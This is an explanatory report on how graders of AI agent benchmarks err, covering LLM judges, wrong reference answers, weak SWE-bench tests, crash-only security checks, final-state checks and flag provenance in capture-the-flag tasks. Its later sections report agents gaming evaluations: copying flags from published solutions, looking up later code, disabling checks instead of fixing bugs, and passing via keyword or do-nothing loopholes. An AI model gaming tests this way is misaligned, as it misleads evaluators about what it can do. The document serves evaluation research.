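Judges do much better when each question is narrow and the standard is explicit. Poeltl and colleagues created MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks in which agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. A spreadsheet with the right totals can still be useless to colleagues, so the rubric has 129 criteria, such as whether the whole timeline is calculated from one labelled date. Fixed rules grade 20 of the criteria, including the accuracy of the final calculations, and an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol judges the other 109.

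To test this judge, the researchers made two versions of a finished spreadsheet for each of the 109 criteria. One clearly met the criterion. In the other, the task's author had introduced an unambiguous fault that was not trivial to spot. The judge graded each of the 218 examples three times, and 98.2% of the 654 verdicts were correct.

The paper counts a reported fault as a "positive", so its error terms are the reverse of those defined earlier. In the second test in the table below, experts and the judge each gave 1,152 verdicts on 12 real spreadsheets made by four agents.

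| Error | The paper's term | Term as defined earlier | Constructed examples | Real spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge reports a fault that isn't there | False positive | False negative (1 − T) | 1 of 327 (0.3%) | 1.8% |
| The judge misses a real fault | False negative | False positive (F) | 11 of 327 (3.4%) | 11.1% |

The judge missed faults about three times as often in real work as in the constructed examples. Faults in an agent's own work can be ambiguous, which the planted faults were not allowed to be. The 654 verdicts are also weaker evidence than 654 independent verdicts would be, because each criterion had only one faulty example, repeated three times.

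The judge's accuracy on the real spreadsheets was still 96.4%. This figure and the error rates imply that about 19% of the criteria were violated and that the judge missed about two faults per spreadsheet. When the judge said a criterion was met, it was right 97% of the time, but a spreadsheet it called faultless could easily contain a fault.

False negatives add up too. If a perfect spreadsheet had to pass all 109 judged criteria, and the judge had a 1.8% chance of wrongly reporting a fault on each, the spreadsheet would have only about a 14% chance of passing. Poeltl and colleagues therefore allow a few reported faults at each of four levels of importance, which raises the chance to 94.6%. This also lets some faulty spreadsheets pass, so they call their pass rates upper bounds. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

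A stronger judge, Claude Fable 5.1, was somewhat stricter when the researchers used it to regrade 303 spreadsheets. In 60% of the cases where the two judges disagreed, the stronger judge was the one that reported a fault. Scores fell by an average of 1.9 points out of 100, and the ranking of the three agents involved did not change.

### Four graders for the same customer-service runs

The results on whole runs are much less reassuring. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) scored 2,160 runs of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks in four ways. The first was the benchmark's official score, which compares the final database and the required actions with a reference. The second was a GPT-4.1-mini judge that read the conversation and the tool calls, and the third was the same judge, also given the company's policy. The fourth was a rule that checked only whether the agent had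 changed the database when the task called for a change and left it unchanged otherwise.

The judge agreed with the official score on only 56.2% of runs, while a judge that passed every run would have agreed on 53.4%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the official score failed. The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but this is less informative than it looks because it passed about 96% of all runs, and two unrelated verdicts with that pass rate would match about nine times in ten.

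Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for agreement by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For the judge and the official score, it is about 0.07. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which grader is wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any grader's verdict. In 11 of these, the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy protected, though the conversation often ended politely. The table shows how well the graders did on those 11 runs, on the 55 runs the annotators considered fully correct, and at judging whether the agent had handled the request correctly. The judges here read the whole conversation, whereas in the main experiment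 the software had shortened long ones.

| Grader | Forbidden changes it passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs it failed (of 55) | Agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing every run | 11 | 0 | 56.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |
| The simple rule | 0 | 2 | 76.6% |
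| The official score | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |

The smaller judge was lenient whatever information it received. GPT-5.6 Sol was better without the policy but became far too strict with it, failing 40 of the 55 correct runs. Missing information therefore explains only part of the judges' errors. Giving a judge more information can change the direction of its errors without making it more accurate.

The simple rule caught all 11 runs with forbidden changes partly because of how Im defined them. Im counted a run among the 11 if the annotators considered the decision wrong and the agent had made a change the task did not call for. The rule fails every run with such a change, so it could not have missed one. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which the annotators found any fault in the agent's decision about whether to change the database. The rule caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught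 34, and the official score caught 40. Most of the faults the rule missed were changes that the task called for but that the agent made with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

The rule also requires knowing in advance whether each task calls for a change. A benchmark includes that information, but a company would have to specify it for every type of request. Even so, the rule costs nothing to run and, with one yes-or-no fact per task, did about as well as the best judge.

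The human labels also have limits. The second annotator works at the same organisation as Im, and the two disagreed fairly often about whether an agent had followed the policy. No grader did better on that question than one that always answered "yes".

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) tries to make judges less lenient by deriving their rubrics from runs with known official scores. The judge can then estimate the official score when the official check is too expensive or unsafe to run. A judge trained this way can also learn the official check's mistakes. This would be a serious drawback on web tasks like those Lù and colleagues examined, where the official rules rejected 44% of successful runs.

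### Verifiers that rejected valid requests

Im also tested whether a verifier could prevent forbidden database changes. Before each change, GPT-4.1-mini checked the agent's proposal against the evidence. In the mildest version, the harness only recorded an objection. In a stricter version, the agent had up to two chances to correct the change, which then went ahead even if it still failed the check. In the strictest version, a change that still failed the check ended the run.

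Without a verifier, agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 runs (11.1%), nearly all of them in the airline tasks. None of the verifier versions reduced this rate significantly. In the retail tasks, where agents made almost no forbidden changes to begin with, the strictest version tended to make results worse, though this too could be due to chance.

The records of two failed runs show how this can happen. The verifier received only a summary of the conversation, containing the last 20 messages, each cut to its first 800 characters. If the summary was still too long, it was reduced to eight messages. In one run, a customer asked for a legitimate change to an order. The order's status began at character 950 of a tool output, so it was cut off before reaching the verifier. The verifier rejected the change five times, mostly because nothing confirmed that the order was still pending, and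 the harness ended the run. In the other run, the customer had proved their identity early in the conversation, but those messages dropped out of the summary. The verifier repeatedly flagged the customer as unauthenticated until the agent gave up.

The harness, rather than poor judgement, caused these false negatives, since a careful person with the same summary might well have refused too. About 59% of tool outputs in the retail tasks were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% in the airline tasks, which fits the pattern in the results. Im did not fix the summary and rerun the experiment, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from the missing text. In both runs, the GPT-4.1-mini judge read a polite conversation and passed the agent, although the agent had not done what the customer asked.

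### When the reference answer is wrong

All these methods assume the reference is right. If it is wrong, an otherwise perfect grader rejects every right answer and accepts only answers that repeat the mistake. If a tenth of a benchmark's references are wrong, an agent that solves 90% of the problems will score about 81%. A score well above 90% would be suspicious, because the agent could reach it only by matching wrong references, perhaps from memory.

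FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The original version had 350 problems, 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. According to Our World in Data, a model submits its answer as Python code and gets one point if the final answer is correct and zero otherwise. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about one problem in 20 needed correction.

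The true number was much higher. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. On 12 June, it released a corrected set that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). That 42% consisted of 135 revised problems and 12 removed ones, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026).

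Some of these errors may have been ambiguous questions rather than wrong reference answers. If all 147 references had been wrong, no model could have legitimately scored above 58%. Scores rose after the correction, but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of posts about the release.

The gap between one in 20 and 42% shows that a second expert reading can be a weak check on problems this hard. Epoch AI says a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. A reviewer who reads a solution and finds it plausible has not solved the problem independently. The errors may also have been worst where checking is hardest, since the corrected set is missing seven of the 50 Tier 4 problems but only five of the other 300.

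Removing a faulty problem and repairing it have different effects. If the faulty problems are mostly hard, removing them makes a benchmark easier, and the new scores are no longer comparable with the old. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) used both methods. Physicists examined answers that had been marked wrong on six benchmarks, first checking whether the question was well posed and the reference correct. In four benchmarks, they excluded any question that failed this check. In the other two, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, they repaired such questions where they could, for example by adding a missing boundary condition.

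For the remaining questions, the physicists decided whether the model had made a mistake or the grader had rejected a right answer. Sorting failures in this order separates flawed questions, grader errors and model errors, which a single score combines. But the method starts from rejected answers, so it can't find wrong answers that the grader accepted. If there were many of those, the corrected scores will tend to be too high. To find them, an auditor also has to sample the accepted answers.

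## Grading by tests and by the final state of a system

A grader can compare a flag, a number or a name with a reference answer. That doesn't work for programs, because two correct programs may share no lines, or for tasks such as rebooking a flight, where the result is a change in a database. Graders therefore run the code an agent writes and inspect the state of a system after the agent has acted on it.

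### How a coding benchmark grades a patch

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, takes its tasks from public Python projects. Each task begins with an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have already resolved. Their change to the code is the reference solution, and the tests they added with it become part of the grader. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the change, but not the tests, and produces a patch (a list of changes to the code).

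1. It applies the agent's patch to the old code and adds the developers' tests.
2. It runs the tests that fail on the old code and should pass once somebody has fixed the issue.
3. It runs the regression tests, which passed before the fix and should still pass.
4. It reads the log to find out which tests passed.
5. It marks the task as solved only if every test in both groups passed.

In an invented example, a web shop has a function `page_count(items, per_page)` that returns the number of pages needed to list some items. The old code is `items // per_page + 1`, where `//` divides and drops the remainder. The reported bug is that ten items at five per page give three pages instead of two. One test checks that ten items now give two pages, and a regression test checks that eleven still give three.

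| Code | 10 items | 11 items | Verdict | 12 items (no test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | 3 | 3 | Fail | 3 |
| Patch A: `items // per_page + items % per_page` | 2 | 3 | Pass | 4 |
| Patch B: `(items + per_page - 1) // per_page` | 2 | 3 | Pass | 3 |

Patch A adds the remainder itself (`%`) instead of one page for any remainder. It passes both tests, but accepting it is a false positive because it returns four pages for twelve items, a case the old code got right.

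Suppose the developers had moved the rounding into a helper function called `ceil_div`, and their test file imported that helper. Patch B is correct, but it contains no function of that name, so the test file would not load and the grader would reject the patch.

A patch must pass every test, so an extra test cannot make the grader accept more patches. An extra test can lower the false-positive rate (F), as a test with twelve items would, or the true-positive rate (T), as the import of `ceil_div` does. A longer test suite is better only if the new tests check what the issue asked for.

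### Wrong patches that SWE-bench accepted

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for patches like A by having GPT-4o write additional tests for SWE-bench. The researchers ran these tests on the reference solution and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests, and flagged every task where the two behaved differently. A difference can also mean that the new test is faulty, so two of them inspected each case. The study covered two subsets of the benchmark, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks that software engineers had screened for OpenAI).

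In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library Seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test included missing values in both x and y. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then differed in length. The patch passed the original test but failed when only x had a missing value.

The researchers found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, some of which are in both Lite and Verified. On these tasks, 170 of the 599 patches (28%) that had passed in Lite were wrong, as were 92 of the 584 (16%) in Verified.

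Other errors came from step 4, reading the log. SWE-bench parses the log with short, hand-written regular expressions, which misread some entries for the web framework Django that run over two lines. In one case, the parser recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. With a corrected parser, the grader rejected 64 patches in Lite and 79 in Verified that it had previously passed.

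Together, the two methods exposed 176 wrong patches in Lite and 169 in Verified, or 345 in total, with patches found by both methods counted once. The overlap implies that better tests alone would have missed 77 of the 169 in Verified, almost half, which were found only with the corrected log reader.

The corrections changed 18 of 44 ranks on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on the Verified one. Most scores fell by only a point or two, but many agents were that close together. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. The corrections rejected seven of its patches and three of devlo's, which left both at 53.6%. These counts are minimums, because UTBoost can examine only tasks that at least one agent has passed, and it misses a wrong patch if no new test uses an input that exposes the error.

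A later study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found far more problems. It first added tests for lines of code related to the fix that the original tests never ran. It then used a language model to write deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch those. This strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously accepted patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

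If all of those rejections are justified, the original grader's precision on these agents was about 80%. The 19.8% is a share of accepted patches, so it isn't F.

Some of the rejections are debatable. One Django issue asked for a change in how the software passes a database password to another program. The reference solution converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches do not. All 25 passed the original test, which used a text password, but they fail the new test, which uses other types of value. Whether they are wrong depends on whether Django has to accept a password that isn't text. SWE-ABS treats this as a requirement, although its summary of the issue doesn't mention it. To reduce the risk of rejecting correct patches, the researchers had a model find and loosen tests tied too closely to the reference solution, and they used a majority vote of three models to decide which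 alternative patches were equivalent to the reference.

### Right patches that the tests rejected

OpenAI audited the same benchmark for the opposite error in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

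In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the task didn't mention. One task asked for a diagram tool, part of the code checker Pylint, to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so working solutions that don't use that name fail, as in the `ceil_div` example. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task didn't describe. The developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues in one change, but the benchmark's task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the problems had miscellaneous faults.

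These are mainly false negatives. The audit was very unlikely to find other kinds of error because it started from problems that a strong model tended to fail. For the same reason, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. The faulty problems it found make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. If their tests rejected every correct patch, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

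The audit and SWE-ABS are consistent, because a single test suite can require a specific function name and also lack a test with twelve items. The first error lowers the score by rejecting correct patches, and the second raises it by accepting wrong ones. Because the errors affect different patches, they may not cancel out for a given agent.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Agents investigated these, and a researcher then classified 200 (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The audit found four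 kinds of fault.

| Fault | What happens | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details that the task doesn't specify | False negative |
| Underspecified task | The tests require behaviour that nobody could reasonably infer from the task | False negative |
| Misleading task | The task points to different behaviour from what the tests require | False negative |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete solution passes | False positive |

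The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading task. The description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the description fails.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the agent-assisted review found in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers found in 9.4%. Both figures may be too low because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes the tests isn't recorded as a failure.

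Without the low-coverage cases, 23% to 25% of tasks had faults that mostly made the tests reject correct patches. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit with a similar estimate, that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. If all of OpenAI's 23% to 25% were impossible to pass, no honest agent could score above about 77%. The best models had already reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. Agents must therefore have passed some of these tasks, by guessing the hidden requirement or knowing the published solution.

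### Security patches that stop the crash

Benchmarks for security fixes often use an even simpler test. They run a proof of concept, an input that makes the vulnerable program crash, and accept the patch if the program no longer crashes. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, one such benchmark, under its original checks, and warns that a patch may only suppress the one crash that the grader tests for.

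Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how often this matters. They collected 112 historical bugs from 84 projects written in C/C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, they took the tests that the project's maintainers had added with their own fix. The grader rebuilt the program with the agent's patch, ran each proof of concept ten times, then ran the project's existing tests and finally the maintainers' new tests.

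| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed maintainers' new tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash for 101 of the 112 bugs, but 33 of those 101 patches failed the maintainers' new tests. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* reports that a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed these tests, and that the model failed on about four in ten bugs overall. The second figure is higher because it includes the 11 bugs where the program still crashed.

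The existing tests rarely caught patches that failed to fix the crash. Of Sonnet 4.0's 112 patches, 25 left the crash in place. Only three of the 112 failed the existing tests, so at least 22 of the 25 ineffective patches passed.

A bug in PHP's `range()` function, which produces a list of values between two endpoints, shows that a patch can stop a crash and still be wrong. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP treated both inputs as text when neither was. The maintainers corrected the rule for recognising text. A more defensive patch, which raises an error unless both inputs are text, also stops the crash and passes the existing tests. However, it rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a mix of number and text that PHP allows by design, and only the maintainers' new test distinguishes the two patches.

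Extra help for the agent can raise the crash score much more than the quality of the fixes. When the researchers showed Sonnet 4.0 the proof-of-concept code for the 62 Go bugs, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

Some of Opus 4.7's 33 rejected patches may have been correct. The maintainers' tests, like SWE-bench's, come from the change that fixed the bug, and OpenAI found many of SWE-bench's tests too strict. Le and colleagues excluded bugs whose fix came without meaningful tests, but acknowledge that some remaining tests may be incomplete or too narrow. They describe the pass rate on these tests as a lower bound on the real quality of the patches. A review of the 33 patches by several engineers, like the one OpenAI commissioned for SWE-bench, would show how many the crash test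 wrongly accepted and how many the maintainers' tests wrongly rejected.

The study also contains one definite false negative. An agent correctly fixed a bug in Fiber, a Go web framework, and then improved a test in a file that the maintainers had also changed. When the grader tried to add the maintainers' version, the edits conflicted, so the tests never ran and the grader recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one complete run. The researchers' standard set-up avoids them by restoring the affected test files before adding the maintainers' tests. According to Le and colleagues, SWE-bench adds its tests in the same way but does not handle these conflicts, so it can penalise an agent for writing its own tests.

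A fault in the harness can also look like a failure of the agent. Claude Code used a second model to check the safety of each command, but the researchers' network could not reach that model, so every command took about two minutes to start. Large projects were the most likely to run out of time because they need many commands.

### KernelBench and random inputs

A grader can also generate its own test inputs. In KernelBench, agents write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, and the grader compares each kernel's output with that of a correct implementation on random input. This form of fuzz testing tries many numbers with little effort, but it tests only the kinds of variation that the designer built in.

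KernelBench tested kernels on different random numbers but kept the data's shape and memory layout fixed. A table of numbers can be stored in memory row by row or column by column. A kernel that assumes row-by-row storage can pass every KernelBench test, yet may give the wrong output when the data is stored column by column. Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels from earlier work and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. Testing with more random numbers in the same shape and layout would not have exposed these false positives.

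The inputs must also be able to affect the output. The ReLU function, common in neural networks, returns zero for every negative number. If all the random inputs are negative, a kernel that always returns zero passes every test.

### Checking the final state

When a task asks an agent to change something, such as a booking, a file or a web page, a state check compares the system after the run with the state a correct run should produce. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the grader compares the final database with a target database, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports that WebArena compares particular elements of the final web page with expected values. OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, also grades the end state and ignores the steps, so an agent that reaches the correct state by an unexpected route still passes.

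The designer has to decide how much of the system to compare. Suppose a customer of the web shop asks an agent to change the delivery address of order 1041. If the grader checks only that address, it will accept a run in which the agent also cancelled order 1042. Checking the entire database would catch the cancellation, but the grader may then reject a correct run because the agent left a harmless note on the customer's account. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking parts of the system that should stay the same, and accepting every end state that a successful run could produce. They also recommend a target state complex enough that an agent can't reach it with a trivial change.

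A single target state can be a problem when the instruction is ambiguous. In a group of WebArena tasks, the agent has to "draft" an email to a shop owner through a contact form, and the grader checks the form for the text. *AgentOccam* (2024) reports that capable agents generally sent the message, which emptied the form and failed the task, and calls these verdicts questionable. The verdicts are reasonable in that a user who asks for a draft may want to read it before it goes out, but the instruction should have made clear that the agent was not to send the message.

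Some graders look for a trace of the action because the state is hard to inspect. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites with known vulnerabilities. One of its attacks makes the database pause so the attacker can infer hidden data from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the command `SLEEP`, but an agent could pass by putting that word anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed the command. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. XBOW's validator for the same type of attack avoids the problem by measuring the delay.

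### An agent that does nothing

In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent checks the booking, consults the policy and refuses. Refusing should leave the database unchanged, so the task's target state is the same as its starting state.

An agent that returns empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes every one of these tasks without reading the policy or telling the customer anything. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while a working agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Doing nothing was enough to pass 6% of the retail tasks.

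An agent's score on such a benchmark averages its ability to complete permitted requests and its ability to refuse forbidden ones. If 62% of requests are permitted and 38% are forbidden, an agent that completes 30% of the permitted requests and correctly refuses 40% of the forbidden ones scores 0.62 × 30% + 0.38 × 40%, or about 34%. An agent that does nothing scores higher, at 38%, because it gets 0% on the permitted requests and 100% on the forbidden ones. Reporting the two groups separately makes the difference between the agents' abilities obvious.

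An agent that did nothing could also pass some WebArena questions, because the model judge accepted an empty reply where the correct answer was "N/A". In another 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the grader looked for a piece of text from the database anywhere in the reply. An agent that printed the whole database would have passed those tasks as well, for a total of 40%.

One remedy is to require the agent to do something even when the right decision is to refuse. In τ²-bench, a run must match both the target database and any messages the task requires, according to *Divergent Paths* (2026). About 8% of OSWorld's 361 tasks are impossible, and according to Epoch AI the agent is supposed to say so. An agent that stays silent therefore gets no credit on those tasks, although one that declared every task infeasible would still score about 8% overall.

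### Corrected versions of the benchmarks

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a later release, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. The 29 include all seven tasks where the paper had independently found that the airline's policy was ambiguous and the grader marked a defensible decision as an error. The new release fixed these seven by rewriting the customer's instructions or the reference actions, but left the policy unchanged. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite reference answers, one allowing a workaround and the other refusing it. The seven tasks are fairer, but new tasks about that clause could still have the same fault.

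WebArena-Verified is one of several corrected versions of WebArena. Its tasks and reference answers have been audited, and its graders give the same verdict every time, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). But it also introduced a new way to reject correct work, because for some tasks the grader checks for a particular browser request. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent called Baya that can create a required forum post without making the request the grader checks for. For such tasks, the researchers therefore kept WebArena's older checks of the resulting website and used only the corrected task descriptions from WebArena-Verified.

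*Surfer 2* (2025), a paper by the developers of a web agent, corrected 71 tasks with wrong labels and replaced text matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. The agent's score of 67.4% with these changes isn't directly comparable with scores from the original grader. The five judges were all the same model, so they probably share many errors.

Reviewers for *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) examined every failed run on a smaller version of WebArena. They changed a verdict to success only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements, and they never let the agent's notes override the observed state of the website. Like the audit of physics benchmarks described earlier, this method can't find false positives, so it can only raise scores. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) describes a revision of WebArena's graders that addressed both false positives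 and false negatives, and made only changes that required no subjective judgement.

Many of OSWorld's browser tasks used real websites, and the graders looked for specific elements on their pages. When the sites changed their layout, addresses or functions, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, a leading open-source agent, by 28 percentage points on the Chrome tasks. But 13 out of 46 is 28%, so the score could have fallen that far only if the agent would otherwise have passed all 13. The figure makes more sense as the largest possible loss.

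The research group XLANG fixed more than 300 problems for OSWorld-Verified, including websites that had changed, ambiguous instructions and unreliable graders. According to Epoch AI, this July 2025 release changed most of the task instructions and grading functions, and the maintainers have since changed another 10% of the instructions. Epoch AI therefore doubts the value of comparing OSWorld scores over time.

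This makes it hard to say how much the corrections to these three benchmarks changed scores. The UTBoost researchers could grade the same patches twice because the tasks had stayed the same, so any difference came from the grader. When the instructions change too, an agent has to do the task again, and its new score reflects both the better grader and the clearer task. To separate the two effects, evaluators could save the final state of every run and apply the old and new graders to tasks whose instructions haven't changed.

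## Correct answers that do not show the task was solved

A grader can make no errors of either kind and still produce a misleading score. It should accept the real flag for the web shop challenge, but if the agent copied that flag from a published solution, remembered it from training or guessed it, the correct answer is no evidence that the agent can break through a flawed login form.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat whether a score reflects ability as a question of internal validity. The documented failures they list include security agents that found flags in online blogs and web agents that navigated to a dataset containing the benchmark's answers. An agent can work out a bug fix or copy it from the project's history, and both fixes can pass the same tests, so an evaluator has to read the record of the run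 to tell them apart.

### Tracing a flag to its source

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* presents a method for doing this, called CTF-ABACUS. It works as follows.

1. The software puts the trace in order. The agents ran in D-CIPHER, a system in which a planner delegates work to other agents, so the software merges their records into one sequence of tool calls and outputs.
2. A model judge labels each step with a phase of a penetration test, such as gathering information or exploitation, and with a technique.
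3. The software finds where the flag first appears and whether it came from the target, an outside source or the agent's own reasoning. The judge identifies the first step that genuinely exploits the target. It has no reference solution, so this part is a judgement.
4. The software assigns the flag's provenance. If the flag came from the target after a genuine exploit, the run is a genuine solve. If it came from the target without one, the exploit is "undemonstrated". Flags from outside sources and from reasoning get labels of their own.
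5. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol judge every run separately, and a further audit compares the labels with the trace. Human experts decide every case in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning.

The researchers applied this to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. They excluded 47 attempts that they could not evaluate. In the remaining 1,388, the agents recovered 1,056 flags.

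| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From the target, after a demonstrated exploit | About 770 | 72.9% |
| Derived in its reasoning, as human experts confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed in the environment, with no demonstrated exploit | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The share of recovered flags backed by a demonstrated exploit ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% on CTFTiny.

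In two of the runs the paper describes in detail, the agent could not have carried out the intended attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro needed to run a program but could not download it because the network address did not work. It called the challenge "well-known" and wrote down the correct flag. Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target website, so it found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from there. An ordinary grader would record both runs as solves, and nobody could tell from the score that the challenges were broken.

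To check the labels, security researchers judged 92 cases again without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" labels and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated exploit" labels. A random sample of that size would contain only about 15 undemonstrated exploits, so the 86.7% figure is rough.

The researchers also tried a much simpler detector, which finds the command whose output first contained the flag and classifies it by keywords. It performed poorly, with an F1 of 0.28 (F1 is an average of precision and the true-positive rate, and a perfect detector scores 1). It flagged 29.0% of the recoveries without a demonstrated exploit and 28.2% of those with one, so it barely distinguished the two. The same command, such as one that prints the readable text in a program, can be part of a careful analysis or can just reveal a flag that the designers left exposed, depending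 on what the agent did before.

### Derived flags lose credit too

When the researchers counted only flags backed by a demonstrated exploit, every model's score fell, by between 17.4% and 22.6%. These figures must be percentage points, since the agents recovered a flag in 76.1% of runs and demonstrated an exploit in 55.5%, an average drop of 20.6 points. The relative drop is about 27%, which is outside the reported range.

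The stricter criterion also removes the 115 flags that agents legitimately derived in their reasoning. Restoring them reduces the average drop to 12.3 points, so about two-fifths of the published correction comes from answers that human experts had accepted as properly worked out. On the challenge rev-76, all six models derived the flag this way. Working out what a program computes by reasoning alone shows at least as much skill as writing a script to do it. The larger figure is correct as a measure of how often the trace contains an observed attack, but it overstates how often agents got a flag without legitimately solving the challenge.

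Some of the 151 exposed flags may deserve credit as well. In easy challenges, finding a flag in a file can be the whole task, and the paper acknowledges that a real solution to a trivial challenge can look like a shortcut. The correction lowered scores most on InterCode-CTF, a set of puzzles from the student contest picoCTF, where they fell by an average of 29.8 points, compared with 11.4 on CTFTiny.

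The new scores also changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. But there were only six models, and their corrections differed by at most 5.2 points, so only models that were already within about five points of each other can have changed places. Each model attempted each challenge only about once, so gaps that small could be due to chance. The researchers found that the choice of benchmark explained far more of the variation in the corrections than the choice of model.

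Removing a few bad challenges would not solve the problem. On a third of the 196 challenges where agents recovered at least one flag, some recoveries were well supported and others were not, even after the researchers gave credit for derived flags. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models.

### Answers found online and exploits skipped

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old evaluation records for passes that did not show the task was solved. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. They divide it into solution contamination, where the agent gets information that reveals the solution, and grader gaming, where the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

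| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of all runs that passed this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code instead of fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

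All four figures are lower bounds, because the model that searched the records may have missed cases. On Cybench, CAISI found only four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. At the time, CAISI did not tell agents that they couldn't look up solutions.

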